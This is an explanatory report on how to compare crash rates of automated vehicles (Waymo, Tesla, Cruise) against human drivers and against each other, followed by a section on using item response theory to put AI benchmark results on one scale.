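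Adjustment can also work in Tesla's favor. Motorhead reports that the share of FSD miles driven off highways rose from 36% to 42% between the safety reports of November 2025 and October 2026, and it treats the drop in miles between collisions as a sign that FSD got worse. At the collision rates in the table, the change in road mix would raise FSD's overall rate by about 7% even if the software stayed the same.

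In Europe the numbers are still small. EVWire (2026) reported Tesla's figures for five countries from April 10 to July 26, which show no highway collisions in 41.9 million kilometers on FSD and 88 in 429.3 million kilometers of manual driving. At the manual rate, FSD would have had 8.6 collisions, so zero is very unlikely to be luck. But a long-run rate of zero is not plausible, and the data are compatible with a true FSD rate of up to about 35% of the manual rate, even before allowing for who chose to use FSD in its first months and on which roads.

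### Waymo's map cells

Waymo's cars have no driver who chooses when to switch the system on, and the company knows where every mile was driven. Its difficulty is finding a comparable human crash rate, because a county's average includes driving in quiet suburbs that robotaxis seldom visit.

*Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024), written entirely by Waymo staff, divides San Francisco, Los Angeles and Maricopa County (Phoenix) into map cells of about 1.27 square kilometers. For each cell, it divides the number of police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles on surface streets in 2022 by an estimate of the miles humans drove there. It then averages the cells' rates, weighting each by Waymo's own miles in that cell, which totaled 21.9 million across all cells up to June 2024. This is the formula for expected crashes, with map cells as the strata.

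Waymo drove more in commercial districts and on routes between dense areas, while human driving was more spread out and residential. In San Francisco, adjusting the human rate of police-reported crashes to match where Waymo drove raised it from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles, an increase of 38%. The table gives the factor by which this adjustment changed the human rate for each kind of crash.

| Crash outcome | San Francisco | Phoenix | Los Angeles |
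|---|---|---|---|
| Reported to police | 1.38 | 1.14 | 1.21 |
| Any injury | 1.38 | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Airbag deployed | 1.32 | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| Serious injury or death | 1.47 | 1.20 | 0.99 |
| Death | 1.10 | 1.16 | 0.93 |

The fatal crashes were too few to show a clear difference in any of the three counties. In Los Angeles, the adjustment raised the human rate for injuries in general by a third but did not change the rate for serious injuries. An analyst therefore cannot apply one correction to every kind of crash in a city.

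A correction also goes out of date as a company expands into new areas. Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a neighborhood with fewer crashes than most of the city. The factor was then below 1, so a comparison with the county average would have made Waymo look safer than it was. The factor rose above 1 as the cars moved into the busy northeast. In Arizona, the factor for police-reported crashes was 1.01 for an early fleet confined to the suburb of Chandler and 1.14 for the later fleet, which also served downtown Phoenix.

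Waymo's staff designed this method, and it raises the human rate in Waymo's favor, which is a reason to check it. But the reasoning is sound, and the early San Francisco miles show that the method can also work against Waymo. The human crash and mileage data in this study are public. An outsider would also need Waymo's mileage in each cell to repeat the whole calculation, and Waymo has regularly published some data of this kind.

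### Nights, weekends and cities

Human crash rates also vary by time of day, and taxi services are busy late at night. Chen and colleagues found that 40% of Waymo's San Francisco miles were driven between 6:30 PM and 3 AM, compared with 24% of human miles in 2016, the year for which they had data. Adjusting the human crash rate to match Waymo's driving hours raised it by 7% for police-reported crashes and 16% for crashes with an airbag deployment.

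The study could not adjust for place and time together because the public mileage figures were not broken down by both at once. It could have multiplied separate adjustments for place and time, but that would assume late nights raise risk by the same proportion in every neighborhood.

Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues filled this gap with hourly traffic data from the company Inrix in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, one of two studies that Waymo announced in 2026. They compared 127 million Waymo miles, driven through September 2025, with human driving in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Between midnight and 4 AM, human crash rates were 2.0 to 4.8 times the average on weekdays and 2.7 to 6.2 times the average on weekends, depending on the place and the severity of the crash. If humans had driven in the same mix of places and times as Waymo's cars, their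 crash rate would have been 1.41 to 1.71 times its usual level.

Compared with that adjusted baseline, Waymo had 82% fewer crashes with any injury, 86% fewer with an airbag deployment and 90% fewer with a serious or fatal injury. Without the adjustment, Waymo would still have been well ahead, with roughly 69% to 75% fewer crashes with any injury.

Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal*, a summary of both studies, also gives the result as 359 fewer injury crashes than humans would have had. Together with the 82% reduction, that implies about 440 expected crashes and 80 observed. More than half of the difference, 189 crashes, came between 8 PM and 4 AM.

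The right human baseline for night driving depends on how Waymo's passengers would otherwise have travelled. Drunk and exhausted drivers push up the human crash rate at 2 AM, and they belong in the baseline if the passengers would have driven home in that state or ridden with someone who was. If they would have taken a taxi with a sober driver, the fair baseline is lower. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) mentions an earlier estimate by Goodall that sober, rested, attentive and cautious drivers crash at two-thirds of the general rate. Using that rate would shrink the 82% reduction in injury crashes to about 73%. The reduction would probably be smaller still late at night, when the gap between good and bad drivers is likely to be widest. Researchers have also built a baseline from ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco, but its records lack the detail on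 damage and injuries needed to match them with Waymo's.

The other 2026 study covered fatal crashes in the 50 most populous American urban areas. On surface streets, drivers in Memphis were involved in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston. A national average would be about three times too high for Boston and three times too low for Memphis. The difference between road types was much smaller. Across all 50 areas, surface streets had 2.3 times the fatal crash rate of freeways. Waymo has not yet driven enough miles for a statistical comparison of its own fatal crashes, and intends these rates as baselines for later comparisons.

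Freeway crash rates also differ from place to place. In the 2025 study, Atlanta's freeways had 2.4 vehicles in injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.7 in Phoenix. The Tesla table above treats all highways in North America as one stratum, so if owners in safer cities use FSD more, some of its advantage is due to those cities. Tesla could check this by splitting its counts by metropolitan area.

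### What weighting cannot correct

Standardization requires a human crash rate, and therefore human mileage, for every stratum. Police record the weather at a crash, but nobody measures how many miles people drive in dense fog, so Chen and colleagues could not adjust for severe weather. Waymo stops its cars in heavy fog, rain or blowing sand, while human crashes in those conditions remain in the baseline. This favors Waymo. The effect is probably small in the cities studied, where such weather is uncommon, but it could be large in a city with long winters. The ratio also contains no information about how a system would perform in a stratum where it has never driven.

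The available mileage figures are often estimates. The federal database that Chen and colleagues used gives no traffic counts for individual local roads. California publishes no breakdown of mileage by road type, so the 2025 study calculated surface-street mileage by subtracting the federal database's freeway mileage from the state total. If the mileage estimate for a neighborhood is 20% too low, the calculated crash rate for its human drivers will be 25% too high.

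In a June letter published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), two senators critical of Tesla urged NHTSA to make companies disclose the miles, road types and operating conditions of their automated driving.

Analysts also have to choose the size of the strata. Large map cells mix quiet streets with busy ones, which Chen and colleagues say tends to pull the adjusted rate toward the county average. Very small cells may contain one crash or none, and a police report that is off by a block can put a crash in the wrong cell. Chen and colleagues chose a fairly coarse grid because of such errors.

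Human crash rates can also be adjusted for crashes that never reach the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Chen and colleagues raised the human injury rate by 47%. The correction is reasonable, because Waymo must report its own crashes whether or not the police come. But it relies on a national estimate, and underreporting may differ between San Francisco and Phoenix. Waymo's results for airbag crashes do not use this correction, so they are a useful check.

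A comparison can also go wrong by mixing units. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. A fleet's record counts each time one of its vehicles crashes, so the human baseline should count crashed vehicles too. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues list several earlier studies that used human crashes per mile instead of crashed vehicles per mile, which made human drivers look safer than they were.

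Unmeasured differences may remain within even the finest strata, but we can estimate how large they would have to be to explain a result. They could explain all of Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes only if its miles were more than five times safer to drive than human miles in the same neighborhoods at the same hours, which is hard to believe. For FSD's 49% reduction, a factor of two would be enough, and drivers who switch the system off in glare, heavy traffic and construction zones could perhaps account for much of that. A slightly different guess about the risk of ordinary roads would be enough to explain Autopilot's 10% reduction.

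## Can robotaxi companies be ranked against one another?

A city choosing between two robotaxi services wants to compare them with each other, not just with human drivers. For most pairs, the public records contain too little data to do this. The best evidence concerns Waymo and Cruise in San Francisco in 2022 and 2023, when Waymo had far fewer crashes per mile. For Waymo and Tesla, which now compete in Austin, the evidence weakly favors Waymo.

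### What the federal crash reports count

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes of automated cars. The order applies to crashes on public roads in which the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a company has five days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist, or a car is towed. It reports less serious crashes monthly.

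At first the monthly reports covered any physical contact. Since June 16, 2025, NHTSA has required a monthly report only if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, the automated car hit something, or no other vehicle was involved. A company no longer has to report that another driver tapped the bumper of its stationary car, but it must still report that its own car tapped someone else's.

This makes sense for finding defects, the order's purpose, but counts from before and after the change are not comparable. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found in *Rise of the machines* that the automated car was standing still in 58% of the incidents they analyzed from 2021 to 2024. In June 2025, the count could have dropped sharply for a company whose minor crashes were mostly caused by other drivers running into its waiting cars, and would have dropped less for a company whose cars hit things.

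No national rule makes companies report how many miles their vehicles drive. NHTSA calls the order an early-warning mechanism and says it is not currently designed for normalized comparisons. The agency plans to make the order a permanent regulation. Waymo, which already publishes its miles, supports fuller reporting, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot*.

### The insurance institute's study

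Teoh and colleagues did their study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. They started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates, partly because Cruise and its owner, General Motors, both reported the same crashes, so the records covered only 977 separate incidents. The researchers were left with 736 after excluding those that happened off public roads, those in which a human was driving, and those that were not really crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car.

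Human drivers report few of their minor bumps, so the researchers read each company's description of what happened and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They tried to ignore the car's expensive sensors and company name. The answer was yes or maybe for 159 incidents, or 22%. These judgments are subjective, but they can be checked against the records, which show that police were involved in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the "no" cases.

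The share differed a lot between companies:

| Company | Incidents analyzed | Possibly police-reportable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 488 | 89 | 18% |
| Cruise | 141 | 50 | 35% |
| Zoox | 53 | 10 | 19% |
| Others | 54 | 10 | 19% |

Waymo had 3.5 times as many incidents as Cruise but only 1.8 times as many that a person might have reported to the police. A comparison based on raw federal counts would therefore have been off by a factor of two even if both companies had driven the same distance.

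The study could calculate a crash rate for Waymo. Waymo's cars had 64 possibly police-reportable crashes in 50 million miles without a driver, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles, excluding freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%.

The human figure combines four urban areas according to how much *humans* drove in each. Los Angeles supplied 41% of the human miles but only 10% of Waymo's, and San Francisco 12% of the human miles but 32% of Waymo's. The study's appendix contains what is needed to redo the sum with Waymo's own mix of cities (rates are per million miles):

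| Urban area | Waymo miles | Human rate | Expected crashes | Waymo crashes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 4.63 | 130.7 | 31 | 0.24 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 2.40 | 38.4 | 25 | 0.65 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 4.01 | 20.7 | 6 | 0.29 |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 3.48 | 1.9 | 2 | 1.04 |
| Total | 50.0 million | | 192 | 64 | 0.33 |

The result is 67% fewer crashes, almost the same as before, partly by luck. Compared with humans, Waymo drove a larger share of its miles in both Phoenix, where the human crash rate is high, and San Francisco, where it is low, and the two differences nearly cancel out. Matching the years as well as the cities gives 69% fewer crashes.

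The city results need more care. Waymo's rate in Austin is 3% above the human rate according to the study, and 4% above according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), but both figures are based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. Two crashes are compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it, so we can learn very little from them about how Waymo drives in Austin.

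Waymo had enough crashes in San Francisco to show that its crash rate was below the study's human baseline, but by only 35%. The difference is probably this small because the baseline covers the whole urban area, including Oakland and the suburbs, whereas Waymo drove mostly within the city. In the study of map cells described earlier, Waymo's own researchers put the human rate for San Francisco County at 5.86 police-reported crashes per million miles, or 8.08 after weighting it toward the streets that Waymo used. Against those rates, Waymo's 25 crashes would be about 73% or 81% below the human level. These percentages are rough because the two studies cover different years and kinds of vehicle, but the choice of human baseline affects the result here far more than the uncertainty in Waymo's crash count.

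### Why two ratios to human drivers do not give a ranking

Suppose Cruise had published its miles and its crash rate had come out at half the human rate. Waymo's crash rate, at a third of the human rate, would still not show that Waymo was the better driver. As in the example of A and B, the ratio also depends on where a company drives, which can greatly distort the comparison.

Two more invented companies, C and D, drive equally well. Both have 0.9 crashes per million miles on freeways and 1.2 in the city. Human drivers again have 1 on freeways and 4 in the city.

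| Company | Freeway miles | City miles | Expected crashes | Observed crashes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 9 million | 1 million | 13 | 9.3 | 0.72 |
| D | 1 million | 9 million | 37 | 11.7 | 0.32 |

C and D have the same crash ratios in each setting: both are only slightly better than humans on freeways (0.9) and much better in the city (0.3). D appears more than twice as good as C overall because of how these ratios are averaged. Each is weighted by the share of the company's expected crashes in that setting, and freeways account for 69% of C's expected crashes but 3% of D's.

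Two companies' ratios can be compared safely if their expected crashes are spread over the strata in the same proportions. They can also be compared if each company's advantage over humans is the same in every stratum, since the weights then make no difference, or if one company's worst ratio in any stratum is better than the other's best. All three comparisons assume that the companies count crashes in the same way and that the human baseline is equally accurate for both.

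These assumptions may not hold for real robotaxis. In the institute's data, Waymo's ratio is 0.24 in Phoenix but 0.65 in San Francisco. If two companies had both used Waymo's software, one only in Phoenix and the other only in San Francisco, the San Francisco company would have looked nearly three times worse, though much of that gap may come from the San Francisco baseline.

A better way to rank two companies is to apply each company's own crash rates to the same mix of roads, leaving out human drivers, as in the first comparison of A and B. With equal freeway and city driving, C and D both come out at 1.05 crashes per million miles, which is correct. This method works only for strata where both companies have driven.

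### Waymo and Cruise in San Francisco

The institute's study gives no rate for Cruise because Cruise did not publish its driverless miles by place and year. Cruise had 41 driverless crashes that may have been police-reportable, fewer than Waymo's 64, but it also drove for a shorter time. It stopped driving in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

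The two sets of crashes also come from different driving conditions. San Francisco was the site of 78% of Cruise's crashes and 39% of Waymo's. Roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less were the site of 88% of Cruise's and 48% of Waymo's. The researchers thought the automated car might have been the main cause in 22% of Cruise's crashes and 16% of Waymo's. Those percentages represent only nine Cruise crashes and ten Waymo crashes, so chance could easily produce the difference between them.

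California offers a way around the missing mileage. Its Public Utilities Commission, which licenses taxi services, collected driverless miles from both companies. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, combined these with crash reports for San Francisco from March 2022 to August 2023:

| Fleet | Miles | Crashes | Per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
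| Waymo, driverless | 994,842 | 14 | 14.1 |
| Cruise, driverless, free rides | 461,045 | 27 | 58.6 |
| Cruise, driverless, paid rides | 266,021 | 17 | 63.9 |
| Uber drivers, 2020 | 139 million | 2,158 | 15.5 |

Cruise's cars crashed 60.5 times per million miles, 4.3 times as often as Waymo's. The counts are small, but chance alone does not plausibly explain the gap, since the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 2.4 to 8.

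Easier streets might explain part of Waymo's lower crash rate. Waymo began in the Sunset, one of the calmer parts of the city, and the commission's data do not show which streets or hours each fleet worked. Chen and Shladover suspected that driverless cars benefited from lighter traffic at night, but Waymo's later research found that human crash rates rise steeply after midnight, so it is unclear which way a correction for hours should go. Adjusting for Waymo's choice of streets in San Francisco changed the human crash rate by 38%, whereas streets alone would have to make a fourfold difference to explain the gap. Waymo was probably the better driver in San Francisco at that time, at least at avoiding the mostly minor collisions in these data. Only two of the 58 crashes involved an injury, both of them Cruise's, which is too few to rank the companies on serious harm.

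The comparison with humans is much less reliable. Researchers who studied leased ride-hailing cars for Cruise estimated that human drivers in San Francisco crash once every 15,414 miles, or 65 times per million miles. Cruise's rate of 60.5 is slightly better than that estimate but about four times the 15.5 for Uber drivers. Uber drivers may not report every minor crash to the company, and Chen and Shladover think the study for Cruise may have counted some crashes twice. The comparison of Cruise with Waymo doesn't depend on either human baseline, because both companies had to report every contact under the same federal rule.

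Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had ten possibly police-reportable crashes in the institute's data but no published mileage from which to calculate a crash rate. That count also combines crashes of cars with and without a person on board.

### Tesla's driverless cars

Tesla's robotaxis had safety monitors on board when the service began in Austin in 2025, and the company started removing the monitors in January 2026. In July, Tesla's head of AI told investors that the cars had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*).

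Even if "notable" meant any crash that a person would report to the police, zero would be weak evidence. Human drivers in Austin have 3.48 police-reported crashes per million miles, so an average driver would expect 1.3 in 380,000 miles. If crashes happen independently, the chance of having none is

e^(−0.38 × 3.48) = 0.27

More than a quarter of such drivers would also have had no crashes. Zero crashes is also consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a rate of up to 7.9 crashes per million miles, more than twice the human rate.

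By the end of June, Tesla had already reported six driverless crashes to NHTSA under the federal order, which has no category called "notable". Motorhead, a newsletter writer critical of Tesla, counts 24 reports from May through September, with three a month through July, nine in August and six in September. Tesla's driverless cars had covered nearly 2 million miles by then, or about 12 reports per million miles.

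Tesla's miles grew faster than its crashes in August and September, although Motorhead describes those months as a surge. Dow (2026), in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*, dates the first million miles to the beginning of September. So there were about 18 crash reports over the first million miles and about six over the second million, which Tesla drove within a single month. That looks like improvement, unless Tesla had moved its cars to easier streets or some of September's crashes had yet to be reported.

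Tesla's 12 reports per million miles cannot be compared with the human rate of 3.48, because many of the reports concern bumps that no one would tell the police about. At the human rate, 2 million miles in Austin would produce about seven police-reported crashes. Tesla's record is better than that if fewer than seven of its 24 reports (29%) involved crashes serious enough to report to the police. The institute found that 22% were that serious across all companies, but under the older rule, which included more trivial contacts. Tesla's rate could therefore be above or below the human rate, and the data do not support Motorhead's headline that Tesla's robotaxis are "less safe than humans".

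A comparison with Waymo avoids some of this difficulty. In the institute's data, Waymo's driverless cars had 372 incidents of any severity in 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million. Tesla's rate was higher even though Tesla had to report fewer kinds of minor crash. But Tesla's rate is based on 24 reports, so the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 8 to 18 per million miles, and its rate for September alone would be close to Waymo's. Tesla's cars were also new to their cities, and nobody has cleaned its reports the way Teoh and colleagues cleaned Waymo's.

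Individual reports show how much cleaning the data matters. In one case, summarized in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, a driverless Tesla in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 mph, and a passenger later claimed to have sought medical care. Few human drivers would call this a crash, but the federal file classes it as a collision with a fixed object that caused a minor injury with hospitalization.

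Motorhead also found five crashes in which a Tesla employee was driving the car remotely, three of them since January. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not proceed by itself before the employee took over. An analyst measuring how well the software steers might leave these crashes out, but a passenger would want them counted, since the employee took over because the software could not continue. None of more than 2,700 reports by Waymo and Zoox describes a crash while someone was driving the car remotely.

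The earlier cars with safety monitors need to be counted separately. *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026) counts 14 crashes by mid-January over an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. Tesla's figure for human drivers is one minor collision every 229,000 miles, so by that measure the robotaxis crashed four times as often. Against a federal estimate of one crash every 500,000 miles, they crashed more than eight times as often. Both comparisons are unfair to Tesla. The 14 crashes include a car reversing into an object at 1 mph and a stationary car in a collision with a bus. The mileage estimate also builds on a figure for *paid* miles, so it may leave out trips without a customer. But the monitors may have prevented some crashes, and the supervised record can't be adjusted for that. Combining it with the driverless record would make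 both harder to interpret.

Gioino notes that Tesla was then the only company to redact every crash description it sent to NHTSA. The order allows companies to request such redactions. The institute's method requires reading the descriptions, so outsiders could not have applied it to Tesla even with perfect mileage data.

More recent figures don't give a reliable crash rate. The new two-seat Cybercab had eight crashes in its first two months of service (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*), but we can't calculate a rate without its mileage. On December 2, Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" robotaxi miles, but it was unclear whether that included supervised driving (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). Dividing the 24 crashes by 10 million miles would give a flattering 2.4 per million, but the crash count stops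 in September and excludes cars with monitors.

Austin could eventually provide a fairer test, since both companies carry passengers there. For one week in October, Tesla's robotaxis drove more miles in the city than Waymo's, although Waymo drove seven times as many nationally (Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). Suppose one company has Waymo's rate of 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles and the other has twice that. Each would have to drive nearly 20 million miles for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. If one company's rate is already well known from a long record, the other needs only about 9 million. Tesla may drive that far without monitors fairly soon, though the miles would be spread over several cities. Comparing fatal crashes will take far longer because they are much rarer.

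### Methods that need no mileage

Some analysts work without the missing mileage by looking at the kinds of crash each fleet has. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) assembles 2,450 federal incident reports covering every company and uses a language model to sort their descriptions into the crash types used in a national sample of police reports. The comparison with human drivers uses the 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024.

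Under every definition Jang tried, two types of crash made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. For crashes in which one car turns across another's path, the driverless share was 23% to 46% of the human share. For single-vehicle crashes, it was 19% to 56%.

These are shares of crashes, so they don't measure how often a fleet crashes. A fleet could lower its share of turning crashes just by having more crashes of other kinds. The same problem affects comparisons between companies. In the institute's data, side-on collisions made up 29% of Cruise's driverless crashes and 17% of Waymo's. Cruise may have been worse at junctions, or Waymo may have had more crashes of other kinds.

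A technique called *quasi-induced exposure* gets closer to a rate. In a rear-end crash between two cars, one car does the hitting. The method assumes that the other car is there more or less at random, as a sample of the traffic. If so, the number of times that other drivers run into a company's cars is a stand-in for how far those cars have driven:

times hit from behind = k × miles

Here k is how often other drivers run into a car per mile. It follows that

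times hitting ÷ times hit = (times hitting ÷ miles) ÷ k

If k is the same for two fleets, comparing their ratios shows how their rates of running into the car in front compare per mile, without knowing the miles driven. For human drivers as a whole the ratio is 1, because every rear-end crash between two of them has one car in each role. Jang found a ratio of 0.121 for driverless cars, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.23, which means they rear-ended another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle rear-ended them.

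The weak point is k, because more drivers will run into a car that brakes abruptly. The car's ratio then falls, so it appears to drive better although it hits just as many cars as before. Jang saw no sign of this in the rear-end crashes, where driverless cars were stationary at impact slightly less often than human-driven ones.

Waymo publishes its mileage, which allows another check. In the institute's data, Waymo's cars ran into another car twice and other drivers ran into them 13 times, a ratio of 0.15. Per mile, Waymo's cars ran into other cars 91% less often than human drivers did, a ratio of 0.09. The ratios differ because other drivers hit Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than they hit human-driven ones, so k was not the same. The method therefore made Waymo look a little worse than the per-mile comparison does. With so few crashes, the difference may be chance, but it does not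 suggest that hard braking makes Waymo look safer than it is.

Quasi-induced exposure could in principle rank two robotaxi companies that work the same streets, but there have been too few crashes so far. When Jang left out Waymo, the dominant operator, the ratio for the remaining companies was 0.143, with an interval from zero to 0.45. That range is wide enough that they could be much better than Waymo at not hitting the car in front, or several times worse. Even a precise ratio would cover only rear-end crashes, not how a car drives around pedestrians.

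Jang also found that some fields in the federal data mean different things for different companies. Waymo enters "none" as the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. An analyst who selects "none" to find driverless crashes gets 455 incidents from Waymo and one from all other companies combined.

Using towing to judge how serious a crash was creates a similar problem. A truck removed only the automated car in 791 crashes and the other vehicle in 159. Companies often tow a car that cannot resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight, so a company with a cautious recovery policy will appear to have more serious crashes.

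Injury counts depend on how many people were in the cars. About half of the driverless cars in these crashes were empty. Among the more serious crashes, someone was hurt in 44% of those with passengers on board and 14% of those without. A company that found more customers and drove fewer empty miles could therefore see its injuries rise even if its cars drove exactly as before.

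## How can different tests be put on one scale?

Item response theory is a family of statistical models developed to compare students who sat different exams. It estimates the test takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together. Analysts now use it on AI systems, most of which have attempted only some of the available tests. It can correct for one developer's tasks being easier than another's, but only if something links the two sets, such as a system that attempted both.

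### Ability and difficulty

The simplest version is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives each system a single number for its *ability*, θ, and each task a single number for its *difficulty*, b. The chance that the system solves the task depends on the gap between them:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A system whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance. If its ability is 1 higher, the chance is 73%, and if it is 2 higher, 88%. The units are called logits. To get from a success rate p back to the gap, the formula is

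θ − b = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

In the Rasch model, an extra logit of ability helps equally on every task. The two-parameter model adds a number a for each task, its *discrimination*:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

When a is large, the chance of success rises steeply with ability, so the task separates systems just below its difficulty from those just above it. When a is near zero, strong and weak systems do about equally well.

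Tests differ a lot in how well they separate systems. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) compares three language models on MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, and on writing simple logical proofs. GPT-4.1 scored 87.6% on MATH 500 and 35% on the proofs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 91% and 94%, and DeepSeek 3.1 scored 91.5% and 49%. Judged by MATH 500 alone, Gemini and DeepSeek would seem about equally good.

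### Why unlinked tests leave the ranking open

Ability and difficulty affect predicted success rates only through their difference, θ − b, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. In the two-parameter model, doubling every ability and difficulty and halving every discrimination also leaves them unchanged. The data therefore don't determine the scale's zero or its unit, and the analyst has to choose both. For example, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives WinoGrande, an old language test, a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1.

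The choice of zero point for the scale is harmless as long as shared tasks or systems connect all the results. But suppose system A attempted only its developer's tasks, and system B only its own developer's tasks. The analyst can then add 5 to A's ability and to the difficulty of A's tasks, leave B and its tasks alone, and get the same predictions. The results therefore fit "A is far better" exactly as well as "B is far better", however many tasks each developer runs. To rank the systems, the analyst needs a further assumption, such as that the two sets of tasks are equally hard.

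Software may include such an assumption without the user's knowledge. Many fitting programs add a small penalty for values far from zero, which helps when data are limited. When the tests are unlinked, a program with this penalty attributes half of each system's θ − b to the system's ability and half to the easiness of its test. It then gives a higher ability estimate to the system with the better score on its own tasks, although nothing in the data supports that ranking.

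### A worked example

In an invented example, two coding agents, A and B, have each attempted their own developer's tasks. An outsider then gives both agents the same *anchor tasks* under the same conditions. To keep the arithmetic simple, all tasks within a set are equally hard.

| Tasks | A solves | A's θ − b | B solves | B's θ − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own | 80% | 1.386 | 60% | 0.405 |
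| Anchor | 40% | −0.405 | 65% | 0.619 |

On the anchor tasks, where A and B face the same difficulty, B leads by 0.619 + 0.405 = 1.02 logits. If the developers' own sets were equally hard, the scores on them would put A ahead by 1.386 − 0.405 = 0.98 logits.

Both results can be right if B's own set was harder. Writing b(A) and b(B) for the difficulty of each agent's own set,

- θ(A) − b(A) = 1.386
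- θ(B) − b(B) = 0.405
- θ(B) − θ(A) = 1.024, from the anchor tasks

Subtracting the second line from the first and putting in the third gives

b(B) − b(A) = 0.981 + 1.024 = 2.005

B's developer chose tasks that were 2 logits harder than A's developer did. A would have solved about 35% of B's tasks, and B would have solved about 92% of A's.

B's lead in this ranking comes entirely from the anchor tasks. Once that lead is known, the developers' own results only show how hard each developer's set was. So publishing thousands more results on private tasks does not help anyone compare a developer's agent with a rival's.

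The number of anchor tasks, on the other hand, matters a great deal. If an agent solves a share p of n tasks, the standard error of its θ − b is roughly

1 ÷ √(n × p × (1 − p))

With 100 anchor tasks, the 95% interval for B's lead runs from 0.45 to 1.60 logits. With 20, it runs from −0.26 to 2.31, so A could still be the better agent. Very easy tasks make poor anchors, because a task that an agent has a 95% chance of solving gives about a fifth as much information about its ability as one it has a 50% chance of solving. A few faulty questions can also cause errors larger than the differences between agents near the top of the scale.

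### Links through other systems

Analysts can also link two tests through a system that took both. Suppose nobody ran the anchor tasks, but a third agent, C, attempted both developers' sets and solved 73% of A's tasks and 27% of B's. C's ability is the same in both cases, so B's tasks must be 1.99 logits harder. Subtracting A's apparent lead of 0.98 puts B ahead by 1.01, almost the same answer as before.

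This link is less precise because it relies on four success rates instead of two. With 100 tasks in each set, the interval for B's lead runs from about 0.1 to 1.9. Unlike the anchor comparison, this link also depends on the developers' own results, so an error in either developer's results would carry over into the ranking.

A and B can also be linked through a chain, in which A shares tasks with C, C with D, D with E, and E with B. If each neighboring pair shares 100 tasks, each link has a standard error of about 0.29 logits. The variances of independent errors add, so over four links the standard error doubles to 0.59 logits. The 95% margin is then ±1.15 logits, which is larger than B's lead.

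Errors that all point in the same direction add up faster than random ones. If each newer system had seen a few more of the old tasks in training, and this inflated its estimated ability by 0.2 logits at every link, the total error after four links would be 0.8 logits, and adding more tasks would not reduce it. A second route between A and B makes the estimate more precise and also provides a check. If the two routes give results that differ by more than chance would explain, something is wrong with the model or the data.

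Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, keeps its own version of a public index, according to the online reference page *Epoch AI*. Its version covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. The scores are not directly comparable with the published index because too few results connect Anthropic's internal tests to the public ones.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

That public index comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. The index applies the two-parameter equation to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. A model's score on a benchmark replaces the chance of success, and each benchmark has one difficulty and one slope (its discrimination).

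Ho and colleagues fitted the first version to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is about a fifth of the scores there would be if every model had taken every benchmark. They left out models with three or fewer scores, since a model links benchmarks only if it has taken several of them. Epoch ran some of the tests itself in a consistent way. The rest came from outside sources, which generally did not use the same *scaffold*, the software that lets a model act as an agent, for every model. (Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the study, and two of its five authors work there. Epoch publishes the code.)

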